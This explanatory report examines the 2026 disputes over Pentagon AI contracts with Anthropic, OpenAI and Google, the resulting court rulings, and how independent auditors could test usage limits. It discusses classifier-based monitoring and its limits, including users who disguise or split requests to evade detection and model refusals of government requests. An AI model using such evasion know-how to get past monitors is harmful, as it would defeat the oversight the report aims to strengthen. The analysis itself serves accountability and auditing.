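# Who checks private AI use agreements between companies and governments, and the case for independent auditing

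## The Pentagon's AI agreements and the question of who checks them

The US Department of Defense buys artificial intelligence from private companies, some of which set conditions on its use. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, summarise documents and write software. They can also carry out tasks on their own when connected to other tools. American defence and intelligence agencies have used one such model, Claude, since 2024. Its maker, Anthropic, forbids certain uses in its terms.

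In 2026 those conditions led to a public break between Anthropic and the Department, two lawsuits, and new agreements with other companies. The public has seen only parts of the agreements, and much of the work runs on classified networks. (Since September 2025 the executive branch has also called the Department of Defense the Department of War, and the court papers use that name.)

### A rule between two parties

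A provider–buyer standard is a rule that one company and one customer agree on for how an AI system may be used. One example is a contract term that bars the Pentagon from using a model for mass domestic surveillance. Such a term may restrict the same uses as a law, but Congress debates and passes laws in public, and they apply to everyone within their scope. A contract binds the parties who signed it. They can change it whenever they both agree, and they don't have to show it to anyone.

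A provider–buyer standard also differs from a published technical standard in that outsiders may not have access to its wording. FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, measures each service against a public list of security controls, so an outsider can look up what an approved service had to satisfy.

The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the result "regulation by contract". She grants that it is flexible, since two parties can settle terms in days, but objects that procurement deals now decide questions about surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight that the procurement system was never designed to answer. She argues that, in practice, enforcement depends less on the contract than on the technical controls the vendor can keep once its model is running inside a government system.

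Much of the reporting suggests that these deals are Other Transaction agreements, a type of US defence contract that falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases. The regulation supplies standard clauses and a default process for resolving disputes. In an Other Transaction agreement, the parties largely negotiate both themselves, so the contract type alone does not show how a dispute would be handled.

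### From prototype awards to "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, one of several awards with that ceiling that year. The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies.

The fullest public account of what came next is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court found that by January 2026 the terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, among other things, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without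 a human decision. These are Anthropic's red lines, the uses it says it will not permit. The Department saw no security risk in the two prohibitions at the time, and granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines.

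On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned that request into a general policy. In an AI strategy memo he ordered that every Department contract for buying AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Such a clause lets the government use a system for any purpose the law allows. Hegseth also told the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman interprets this as covering the safeguards built into a model as well as the contract terms. Her interpretation is reasonable, although the sentence mentions only usage policy, because a model that refuses lawful orders limits its use whether or not the contract mentions refusals.

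Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

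Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the designation. The formal determination, the first against an American firm, followed on 3 March.

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" as the baseline and tied its limits on surveillance and weapons to existing laws and Department policies. It also cited its safety stack, the technical safeguards it runs around the model. Users and employees protested, and by 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published amendments on social media.

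More companies followed on 1 May. Tanya Noury of Military Times listed seven that had agreed to deploy their systems on classified Pentagon networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for computing environments that hold secret information (IL6) and more highly classified information (IL7). These levels indicate how well an environment protects information, but not how people use a model inside it.

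Meanwhile, the Department was moving its classified work off Claude. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent had moved, including all the work on Maven, the military software platform built by Palantir, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The figure comes from Michael, who had negotiated against Anthropic and written the memorandum that justified its designation. He also gave a reason for the move unrelated to the dispute, saying the Pentagon had made a mistake in relying on a single model, whoever made it.

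### Two statutes and two rulings

The Department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement statute, in federal district court in California. It challenged the other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit because that law sends challenges to an appeals court.

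On 27 August, the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. It also held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. By then, the government had retreated from its central technical claim, that Anthropic kept a back door into its deployed models. The company cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the Department has it. The court said that the Department remained free to choose its vendor.

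The D.C. Circuit, however, upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court held that the 2018 Act requires no hostile motive and that the Secretary needed only a reasonable basis for his concern that Claude might refuse to work during an operation. The majority found that basis in Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a potential operation would breach its terms.

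The California court had looked at what appear to be the same episodes and gave them much less weight. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had raised a question about Claude's use in the operation, but Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Even so, the rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. By Steptoe's account, the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motive. It read the statute in its own case as not requiring a bad motive, and the dissenting judge disagreed with that reading.

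On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the petition was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

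At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had defeated one designation and was still subject to the other. Contractors that build on Claude for federal work still faced legal risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned in November. The companies that had accepted lawful use as the standard were on the classified networks. Both designation cases concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier, and neither required a court to determine whether anyone had kept to a usage limit.

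### The same idea in civilian purchasing

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's civilian buying, proposed a clause in March 2026 that would have extended the "any lawful" purpose requirement to civilian contracts. The clause would also have barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a vendor's "discretionary policies".

After industry objected that the draft was too broad, GSA published a revision in June and a final version on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes several ways in which the final clause is narrower. It applies only when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. GSA also replaced its demands for ideological neutrality with a duty to make reasonable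 efforts towards accuracy and objectivity.

GSA kept the rule that its clause overrides a vendor's policies or terms of service where they conflict, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley. A company therefore cannot use its standard usage policy to override terms it has accepted in the clause.

The GSA clause took effect on 19 October. It requires vendors to give the government commercially reasonable means of overseeing a system and tracing what it did, including a summary of recorded steps, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may also run its own automated assessments and suspend the model at any time. These powers are useful for checking a product, but they belong to the customer. GSA issued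 the clause as a class deviation, a policy change it can apply at once or rescind, and says formal rulemaking with public comment will follow. Outsiders can at least read and debate this text, unlike most of the Pentagon's agreements.

### Who decides what the military may do

The government's case is about who has authority over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Michael wrote that the company had insisted on terms that would restrict the Department more than the law does. He later declared that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage limits themselves.

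The argument does not depend on what happened at that meeting. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. AFPI's Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he says it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A commander in the middle of an operation also has good reason to want a tool that does not depend on a vendor's consent.

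Anthropic replies that it never wanted to run operations. Amodei said in February that the Department makes military decisions, not private companies, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the two red lines on different grounds. On surveillance, the company argued that AI changes what the government can do to Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An analyst's search of one person's records by hand may be lawful and have limited effect, but a model could do the same for millions of people. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

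Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. A better model might resolve that concern, but it would not close a gap in surveillance law and might make the gap matter more.

Much of the disagreement is over the word "lawful". If existing law already forbids every use Anthropic fears, a red line repeats the law, and the dispute is mostly about who interprets it. But if the law doesn't forbid some of those uses, a contract allowing "any lawful use" permits them. Thayer's argument is strongest where everyone agrees that an operation is lawful. Tillipman points out that the government is often the only one interpreting the law when the AI is used, and that any review comes months or years later.

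### Monitoring, evaluation and audit

Whoever sets the limits, somebody has to find out whether users stay within them.

Monitoring means watching a system while people use it. Staff may read the logs, or part of the work may fall to a classifier, a program that flags requests or outputs that appear to belong to a prohibited category. Evaluation means giving a model prepared questions or tasks and scoring the results. An audit checks specific claims against stated criteria. In an independent audit, neither party controls the examiner, who has access to information the public does not.

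Suppose the promise is that nobody will use a model for mass domestic surveillance. An evaluation might show that the model refuses most such requests in a test, but it wouldn't show whether a real user has ever made one. Monitoring might catch a real request if the monitor was running and someone looked at the results. An auditor would start from a claim such as "no prohibited use took place between January and June", settle what counts as prohibited use, and examine the logs. The auditor would also check that the logs were complete and ask what happened to the requests the monitor flagged.

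The Department and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude Gov model before approving it for use, and a limited monitor recorded risk scores for users' prompts. But Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not intervene. The California court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and found that the company could not directly see how the Department used the model. This finding does not suggest that the Department broke the limits, but it means that if the Department had, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only if someone chose to tell the company.

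OpenAI claims a stronger position, saying that its arrangement lets it run and update classifiers and verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. Outsiders must take the company's word for that, and the Department's word that its use is lawful. Both have an interest in the agreement continuing, so outsiders need more than their assurances to believe that they are keeping to the limits.

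## Turning contract language into claims that can be tested

A checker has to work from a contract's exact wording, because the contract may be narrower than the company's public summary of its red lines. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a red line. The contract language further down the same page bars that use only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. A checker could show a breach of the red line by finding any case in which the model directed such a weapon, but to show a breach of the contract, they would also have to show that some rule required human control in that case.

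### What outsiders can read

OpenAI has published more of its contract wording than Google or Anthropic, but only two paragraphs on 28 February 2026 and two sentences on 2 March. It describes other terms without quoting them, including its "full discretion" over the safety stack and its right to end the contract if the government breaks the terms. An unpublished definition or exception could change what the published passages mean.

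Government records add a little information. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight". A checker could learn a great deal from it, but the government blacked out all of it. The Google and xAI documents have no such section, but this is weak evidence about their classified work because The Intercept was still waiting in September for the agreements that cover it.

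Outsiders may not know which version of a contract the parties signed. One of the released documents called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely turn down a military request. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said the document was an earlier draft and that the company had rejected the wording. But the records request had asked for final contracts only, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. An auditor would need a signed copy from each side and should compare the two first.

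Google's terms are known only through the press. The technology news outlet The Information reported them in April, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) repeats the main phrases. A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" wording, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The Information's account is still the only source for the sentence on surveillance and weapons and for the term on safety settings.

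None of Anthropic's contract wording is public. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi was confident, partly from private sources, that the 2025 contract expressly prohibited both uses Anthropic objects to, and the California court's findings support this. The Department's last offer to Anthropic isn't public either, but Anthropic said the offer "made virtually no progress" on either use (Fortune, 2026).

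| Terms | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: lawful purposes, weapons, surveillance | Published in excerpts | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: control of the safety stack, termination, exclusion of intelligence agencies | Described, wording unseen | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: "System Oversight" section | Unseen | Blacked out in the papers released to The Intercept |
| Google: lawful use, no veto, safety settings | Reported | The Information, repeated by eWeek; an official confirmed the lawful-use wording |
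| Anthropic: 2025 contract and the Department's last offer | Unseen | Descriptions by Anthropic and the California court |

### OpenAI's clauses

The excerpt of 28 February opens by permitting the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI has not published a definition of either of the last two phrases. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful request.

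Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, suggested that the problem would not arise. According to *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026), she wrote that the Department had told the company to "refuse whatever requests you want" so long as it did not try to govern operations through usage policies. But OpenAI later said that the Department had at some point proposed the wording on minimal refusals. Mulligan may have been describing only the final talks.

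Under the weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause also cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. But The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out that this directive does not require a person to approve each use of force. The directive calls for an "appropriate level of human judgment" and leaves "appropriate" undefined. If that standard amounts to less than human control, the directive alone would never trigger the prohibition.

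OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. The Decoder objects that a drone could get its targeting decisions from a server. The clause also requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before anyone deploys AI in such systems, and this requirement is easier to check because testing produces records.

In intelligence work, the Department must handle "private information" in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with two intelligence statutes, an executive order on intelligence activities and its own directives. It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Glover reports that Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told The Verge that such wording is "not a complete prohibition" and leaves leaders room to choose.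 Read literally, the restriction would permit monitoring under any constraint, however weak.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the term "private information" also left a gap, because it did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers. The amendment of 2 March was meant to close that gap. Its first sentence states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

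In one respect this goes further than OpenAI's red line, because the word "mass" has gone. Deliberate surveillance of a single American would break it. Three other features make it narrower:

- **"Intentionally".** The digital rights group EFF objects that the government has insisted for years that it surveils Americans only incidentally, while collecting foreigners' communications. Tillipman warns that this one qualifier could swallow the prohibition.
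- **"Consistent with applicable laws".** These words open the first sentence. They could make the prohibition depend on those laws or merely reinforce it. Tillipman concludes from the rest of the agreement that they refer back to laws that the Pentagon interprets.
- **"The Department understands".** This records one party's reading of the limit. The published text does not settle what happens if the Department comes to read it differently.

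OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that intelligence agencies "like the NSA" (the National Security Agency) would not use its services, but it quoted no contract wording for this. In its announcement, OpenAI said that serving those agencies would take "a new agreement", whereas Altman, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), wrote of "a follow-on modification" to the existing one.

A checker would need a list of the excluded agencies. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson found that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million training contract with the military's cyber command at the time. The command is not the NSA, though one person has headed both, so the contract doesn't show that anyone broke the promise. Even a complete list would not settle whether an excluded agency could ask another part of the Department to run a task for it, a question Laperruque (2026)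 raises in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*.

### What Google accepted and what Anthropic sought

One sentence in the reported Google contract deals with both mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets. It states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" these purposes, and it ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control". That last phrase clearly qualifies the limit on weapons. If it also qualifies the limit on surveillance, the contract might allow mass surveillance with human oversight.

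Google also accepted that it has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. He may be right, but outsiders can't rule out that another term makes the limits binding.

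The company must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. This is the easiest of the reported Google terms to test, since each request and each change should leave a dated record. A checker would want those records anyway, because a loosened filter may stop flagging uses the contract discourages.

Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, that would apply even to lawful uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons but gave only an example of mass surveillance. His example was that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

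The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the Department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He and Amodei could both have been sincere if they meant different things by "mass surveillance".

### Three kinds of clause

These terms fall into three kinds, and each needs different evidence to show a breach.

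A **flat prohibition** forbids a named use even where the law would permit it. Anthropic sought clauses of this kind. One proven instance is a breach, and the checker needs only facts, not a ruling on the law. The clause still needs definitions. If it bars "mass" surveillance, somebody has to decide whether a search covering 500 people counts.

A **prohibition by reference to law** forbids a use only to the extent that some law or policy forbids it. Most of OpenAI's published limits work this way. The checker has to establish what happened and then find out what the law or policy required, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether there was a breach.

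A **statement of intent**, such as "is not intended for" in the reported Google contract, records what the parties expect or hope. It could still be true if the Department later used the system for mass surveillance, because it describes what the parties had in mind when they signed. "Should not be used for" is closer to a rule, though lawyers who wanted an obligation would normally write "shall not".

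### Who decides what "lawful" means

Tillipman objects to OpenAI's approach mainly because a contract that refers to law leaves the Pentagon to interpret it. Anthropic wanted to keep the power to enforce its own limits, while OpenAI tied similar limits to legal authorities that the government interprets and, in the case of Department policy, writes. She thinks the government accepted this because it removed the risk of a vendor disabling the system during an operation.

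OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so that a later change would not loosen the limits. Mulligan said the company had accepted "all lawful uses" but required the Department to define the relevant laws in the contract.

Fixing the law as it stood at signing would deal with later changes in the law, but it would not stop the government from reading the same law differently or forbid anything already legal that day. The published wording also only partly supports the claim that the contract does this. It cites Directive 3000.09 by the date of a particular version, 25 January 2023, but gives no date for the executive order and describes the other directives only as "applicable". The two intelligence statutes are listed with the years Congress passed them, and Congress has amended both since. A term that fixes the version of each may exist elsewhere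 in the contract, but as Tillipman says, the public cannot assess it without the full text.

The parties seem to have disagreed about the law from the start. When a user on X asked Mulligan whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, she answered, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this." In March The Intercept (2026) contrasted her answer with a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described the government, including the Department of Defense, collecting such data. If one side thinks a practice is illegal and the other already engages in it, the phrase "all lawful purposes" hides their disagreement. The amendment of 2 March addresses this practice, but the phrase could hide a similar disagreement about a practice that nobody thought to ask about.

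Some of the government's legal reasoning is also secret. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its explanation of how buying commercial data fits with the Fourth Amendment in light of that ruling, and that no independent court has reviewed the practice. He adds that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision of one of the statutes the OpenAI contract cites. An auditor with only the text of the laws could not tell how officials were applying them.

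Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Emil Michael defends the legal standard by arguing that one company can't be allowed to control the military's rules and policies. A legal standard also means that commanders don't have to follow a different set of limits for each vendor's model. But these are arguments about who should set the limits, and someone who fully accepts them could still want an outsider to see how the Department interprets those limits.

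### The surveillance clause as a test

To test OpenAI's amendment of 2 March over six months, an auditor would check the claim that nobody intentionally used the system for domestic surveillance of Americans between 1 January and 30 June.

The auditor first needs the parties to define their terms:

- **The system.** Does it include OpenAI models that reach the user inside another contractor's software?
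- **U.S. persons.** The surveillance statutes cover citizens and permanent residents, but the Fourth Amendment also protects some other people in the country.
- **Surveillance, tracking and monitoring.** The government has long held that "surveillance" means collecting data and not searching it afterwards, according to Laperruque. A language model mostly does the searching, so this definition could decide the whole audit.
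- **Personal or identifiable information.** Does it include location records without names if the model could work out whose they are?
- **Intentionally.** Must the user have set out to watch Americans, or is it enough to know that the results will include them?

The table then lists the events that would show a breach and the records of those events. The last column is partly a guess because the published text doesn't specify who keeps the logs.

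| Event | Record needed | Probable holder |
|---|---|---|
| The Department buys data that includes Americans | Purchase contract, description of the data | The Department |
| Someone connects the data to the model | Access settings, change log | The Department or the cloud operator |
| A user asks about an American and the model answers | Prompt, answer, user, time, files searched | The Department, the cloud operator or OpenAI |
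| A classifier flags the request | The flag and the reviewer's decision | OpenAI, if it runs the classifiers as it says |
| The user has a reason for asking | Tasking order, legal approval | The Department |

Probably no single party holds all of these. The tasking order matters because "intentionally" concerns the user's purpose, which a prompt often won't reveal.

The auditor then needs a rule for deciding. A reasonable one would find a breach if the records show that:

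1. the request ran on the system during the six months;
2. it concerned at least one identifiable American;
3. it sought that person's movements, communications, associations or beliefs; and
4. the user meant to get information about Americans.

The claim passes if the records are complete and no request meets all four conditions. If logs are missing, the result is "undetermined", because counting missing logs as a pass would reward whoever failed to keep them.

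An auditor who reads only a sample can support a claim that breaches are rare, but not that there were none. If a random sample of 3,000 requests contains no breach, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that breaches make up less than about one request in 1,000. In a system that handled a million requests, that would still allow for nearly 1,000 breaches.

Real data shows the limits of the rule. Laperruque describes how U.S. Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 per cent of them were American, the data covered nearly a million Americans. Analysts might use the model to search a similar dataset.

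One analyst asks where a named American went in March. That is deliberate tracking with purchased data, and it is a breach.

Another analyst asks which phones were near a building overseas, and six of them belong to Americans. The analyst was looking for foreigners, but anyone who knew the dataset could have expected some Americans in the results. The published wording does not settle whether this is a breach. It is one if "intentionally" covers results that the analyst could foresee, but not if the word refers only to the analyst's aim.

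A third analyst prepares a threat assessment before troops deploy to an American city, and the model searches data the Department already holds. The amendment covers the "use" of purchased data, which suggests a breach. But if the Department says searching is not surveillance, tracking or monitoring, the auditor has no published definition to check that claim against.

The auditor should report such cases separately, as undecided, and the parties should settle them before the next audit. Tillipman offers two remedies for incidental results. The contract could define domestic surveillance to include results that a user could foresee, or it could treat each incidental result as an event with its own procedure. Under such a procedure, the second analyst might have to report the six Americans and delete their records within a week. An auditor could check whether both steps were taken without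 working out what the analyst intended.

### Clauses that no evidence can fail

Some clauses are worded so that no log entry could prove a breach. If a contract says the system "is not intended for" mass surveillance, using it for mass surveillance would not contradict that statement. Read literally, a ban on "unconstrained monitoring" allows any monitoring that has some constraint. OpenAI's weapons clause also cannot be breached if no law or policy requires human control. An auditor could report that the parties had complied with all three clauses, and readers would still learn nothing about how the military had used the model.

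The surveillance half of Google's reported sentence could become testable if it read something like this:

> The government shall not use the AI System to search commercially acquired records about identifiable U.S. persons unless a court has authorised the search. The government shall log the user, data and purpose of every such search and keep the log for five years. A search missing from the log is a breach.

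This version specifies an obligation, an event that either happened or did not, and a record of that event. It also counts a missing record against the party that should have kept it. The auditor could find missing entries by comparing the log with the cloud operator's own usage records.

The Department would almost certainly refuse, because the court order goes beyond what it believes the law requires. A second version could keep the lawful-use standard and still give the auditor something to test:

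> Before any such search, a Department lawyer shall record the legal authority for it and make that record available to the auditor. A search without a record made beforehand is a breach.

Here the government still interprets the law, but it must commit to an interpretation before it acts. The auditor can check whether the lawyer wrote the record before the search and whether the search stayed within it, but not whether the lawyer was right. Laperruque recounts that in 2001, Justice Department lawyers wrote memos claiming that dragnet surveillance of Americans was legal, and officials treated the memos as law for years before the government revoked them. An auditor who checked only that a memo existed would have passed the surveillance that the memo approved.

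## What the provider can check

The provider may be the first to notice a breach, because it knows the model best and sometimes runs the software around it. OpenAI has claimed more ability to detect breaches than Google or Anthropic has. In February it wrote that its deployment architecture would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It based the claim on running the model only in the cloud, operating the safety stack itself and placing staff with security clearances alongside the Department.

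### Cloud hosting

A cloud-only model stays on a data centre's servers, and users send it requests over a network. Every request passes through a point where somebody can record, scan or block it. A copy on a drone or a laptop, or one that the customer downloads, can work without any such point. *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a source who said that NVIDIA's agreement covers its Nemotron models, which NVIDIA publishes for anyone to download. If the Department runs them itself, NVIDIA cannot see the requests.

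Cloud hosting alone doesn't let the provider see how its model is used. Anthropic supplied Claude through outside cloud companies, yet it told the D.C. Circuit in April that it had no visibility into the deployed model and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). What the provider can check depends on who runs the software around the model and who may read that software's records. Anthropic could not read the scores from the monitor on Claude, whereas OpenAI says it runs its own classifiers.

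Both companies had reasons to describe their access as they did. Anthropic was answering the charge that it might interfere with its own model, and Newsday reported that it stressed it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks. OpenAI stressed how much control it kept because people feared it had given up its limits. The California court examined the evidence and agreed with Anthropic. OpenAI's announcement offers no test result or outside review to support its claim.

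### What the safety stack records

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, and says it is not giving the Department versions without that training. A classifier may also score the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or flags it for review. Monitoring records details such as the text, account, time and score. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's general protections.

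Refusals, flags and logs provide different evidence. A refusal shows that the model gave no help with that request, but the user may have got the answer another way. A flag shows only that the text resembled a prohibited use. A complete log is more useful because someone can search it later for uses that nobody had thought to flag.

A classifier reads text, but whether a use is prohibited often depends on facts outside the text. Suppose an analyst pastes in a table of phone locations and asks the model to work out where each owner lives. The request could be worded identically in three different situations. If the phones were at a foreign port, this may be ordinary intelligence work. If they were at a protest in Ohio, it is probably the kind of surveillance that OpenAI's March amendment prohibits. If an instructor invented the table for a training exercise, no one is being surveilled.

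Applying the principles for national security work that OpenAI published in July also requires outside facts. OpenAI opposes domestic use of AI for "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring", so a classifier would need information about whether anyone had authorised the request. OpenAI also opposes the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", which need not mean a human decision on every action. A classifier may detect a request to rank targets, but it can't detect whether an officer will study the ranking for an hour or approve it in ten seconds. OpenAI warns that human reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess it.

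Software agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, make the text even harder to interpret. An agent might open a file, sort a list and look up an address. Each step can look harmless on its own, so a classifier would have to read the whole sequence. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted the Department's announcement that more than 1.3 million employees had generated tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months.

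Some users will also disguise a request or split it up to avoid detection, so a test on people who have nothing to hide will overstate how much deliberate misuse a classifier catches. An analyst who believes superiors have authorised the work has less reason to disguise it, so officially approved misuse may be easier to detect than one person's private snooping.

### An illustrative month

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000,000 requests in a month are prohibited, and that the classifier flags 90 per cent of the prohibited requests (its sensitivity) and 0.5 per cent of the permitted ones (its false-alarm rate).

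| | Prohibited | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 5,000 | about 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 994,900 | about 994,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged requests are actually prohibited. The classifier also misses ten prohibited requests, so even a provider that reviewed every flag perfectly could not rule out a breach.

Reviewers have to find the 90 real cases among the 5,090, which arrive at about 170 a day. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take roughly 850 hours, or the full-time work of five or six people. The reviewers would need clearance for the network and permission to see the programme. In a case like the phone table, they would also need the Department's tasking order or legal approval. A cleared OpenAI employee without those documents could do little more than the classifier had already done. A Department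 employee could get them more easily, but then OpenAI would be relying on its customer's review.

The real volume may be higher. Even 20 million prompts in five months is four million a month, and at the same rates the classifier would flag about 20,000 a month. The Department's count appears to cover all its AI use, so any one company's share would be smaller.

The result also depends on how common misuse is. If an office set up a surveillance programme that sent 10,000 prohibited requests in the month, the classifier would flag 9,000 of them along with about 4,950 permitted requests. Nearly two in three flags would then be correct. Classifiers are therefore better suited to finding a large programme than a single improper search. They could still miss the programme, because its requests would probably share a template, and a classifier that misses one is likely to miss most of the others.

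A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will miss more misuse. The threshold matters more if the stack blocks requests as well as flagging them. In the illustrative month, blocking would cause 5,000 permitted requests to fail, and the Department would have good reason to complain.

### Published error rates

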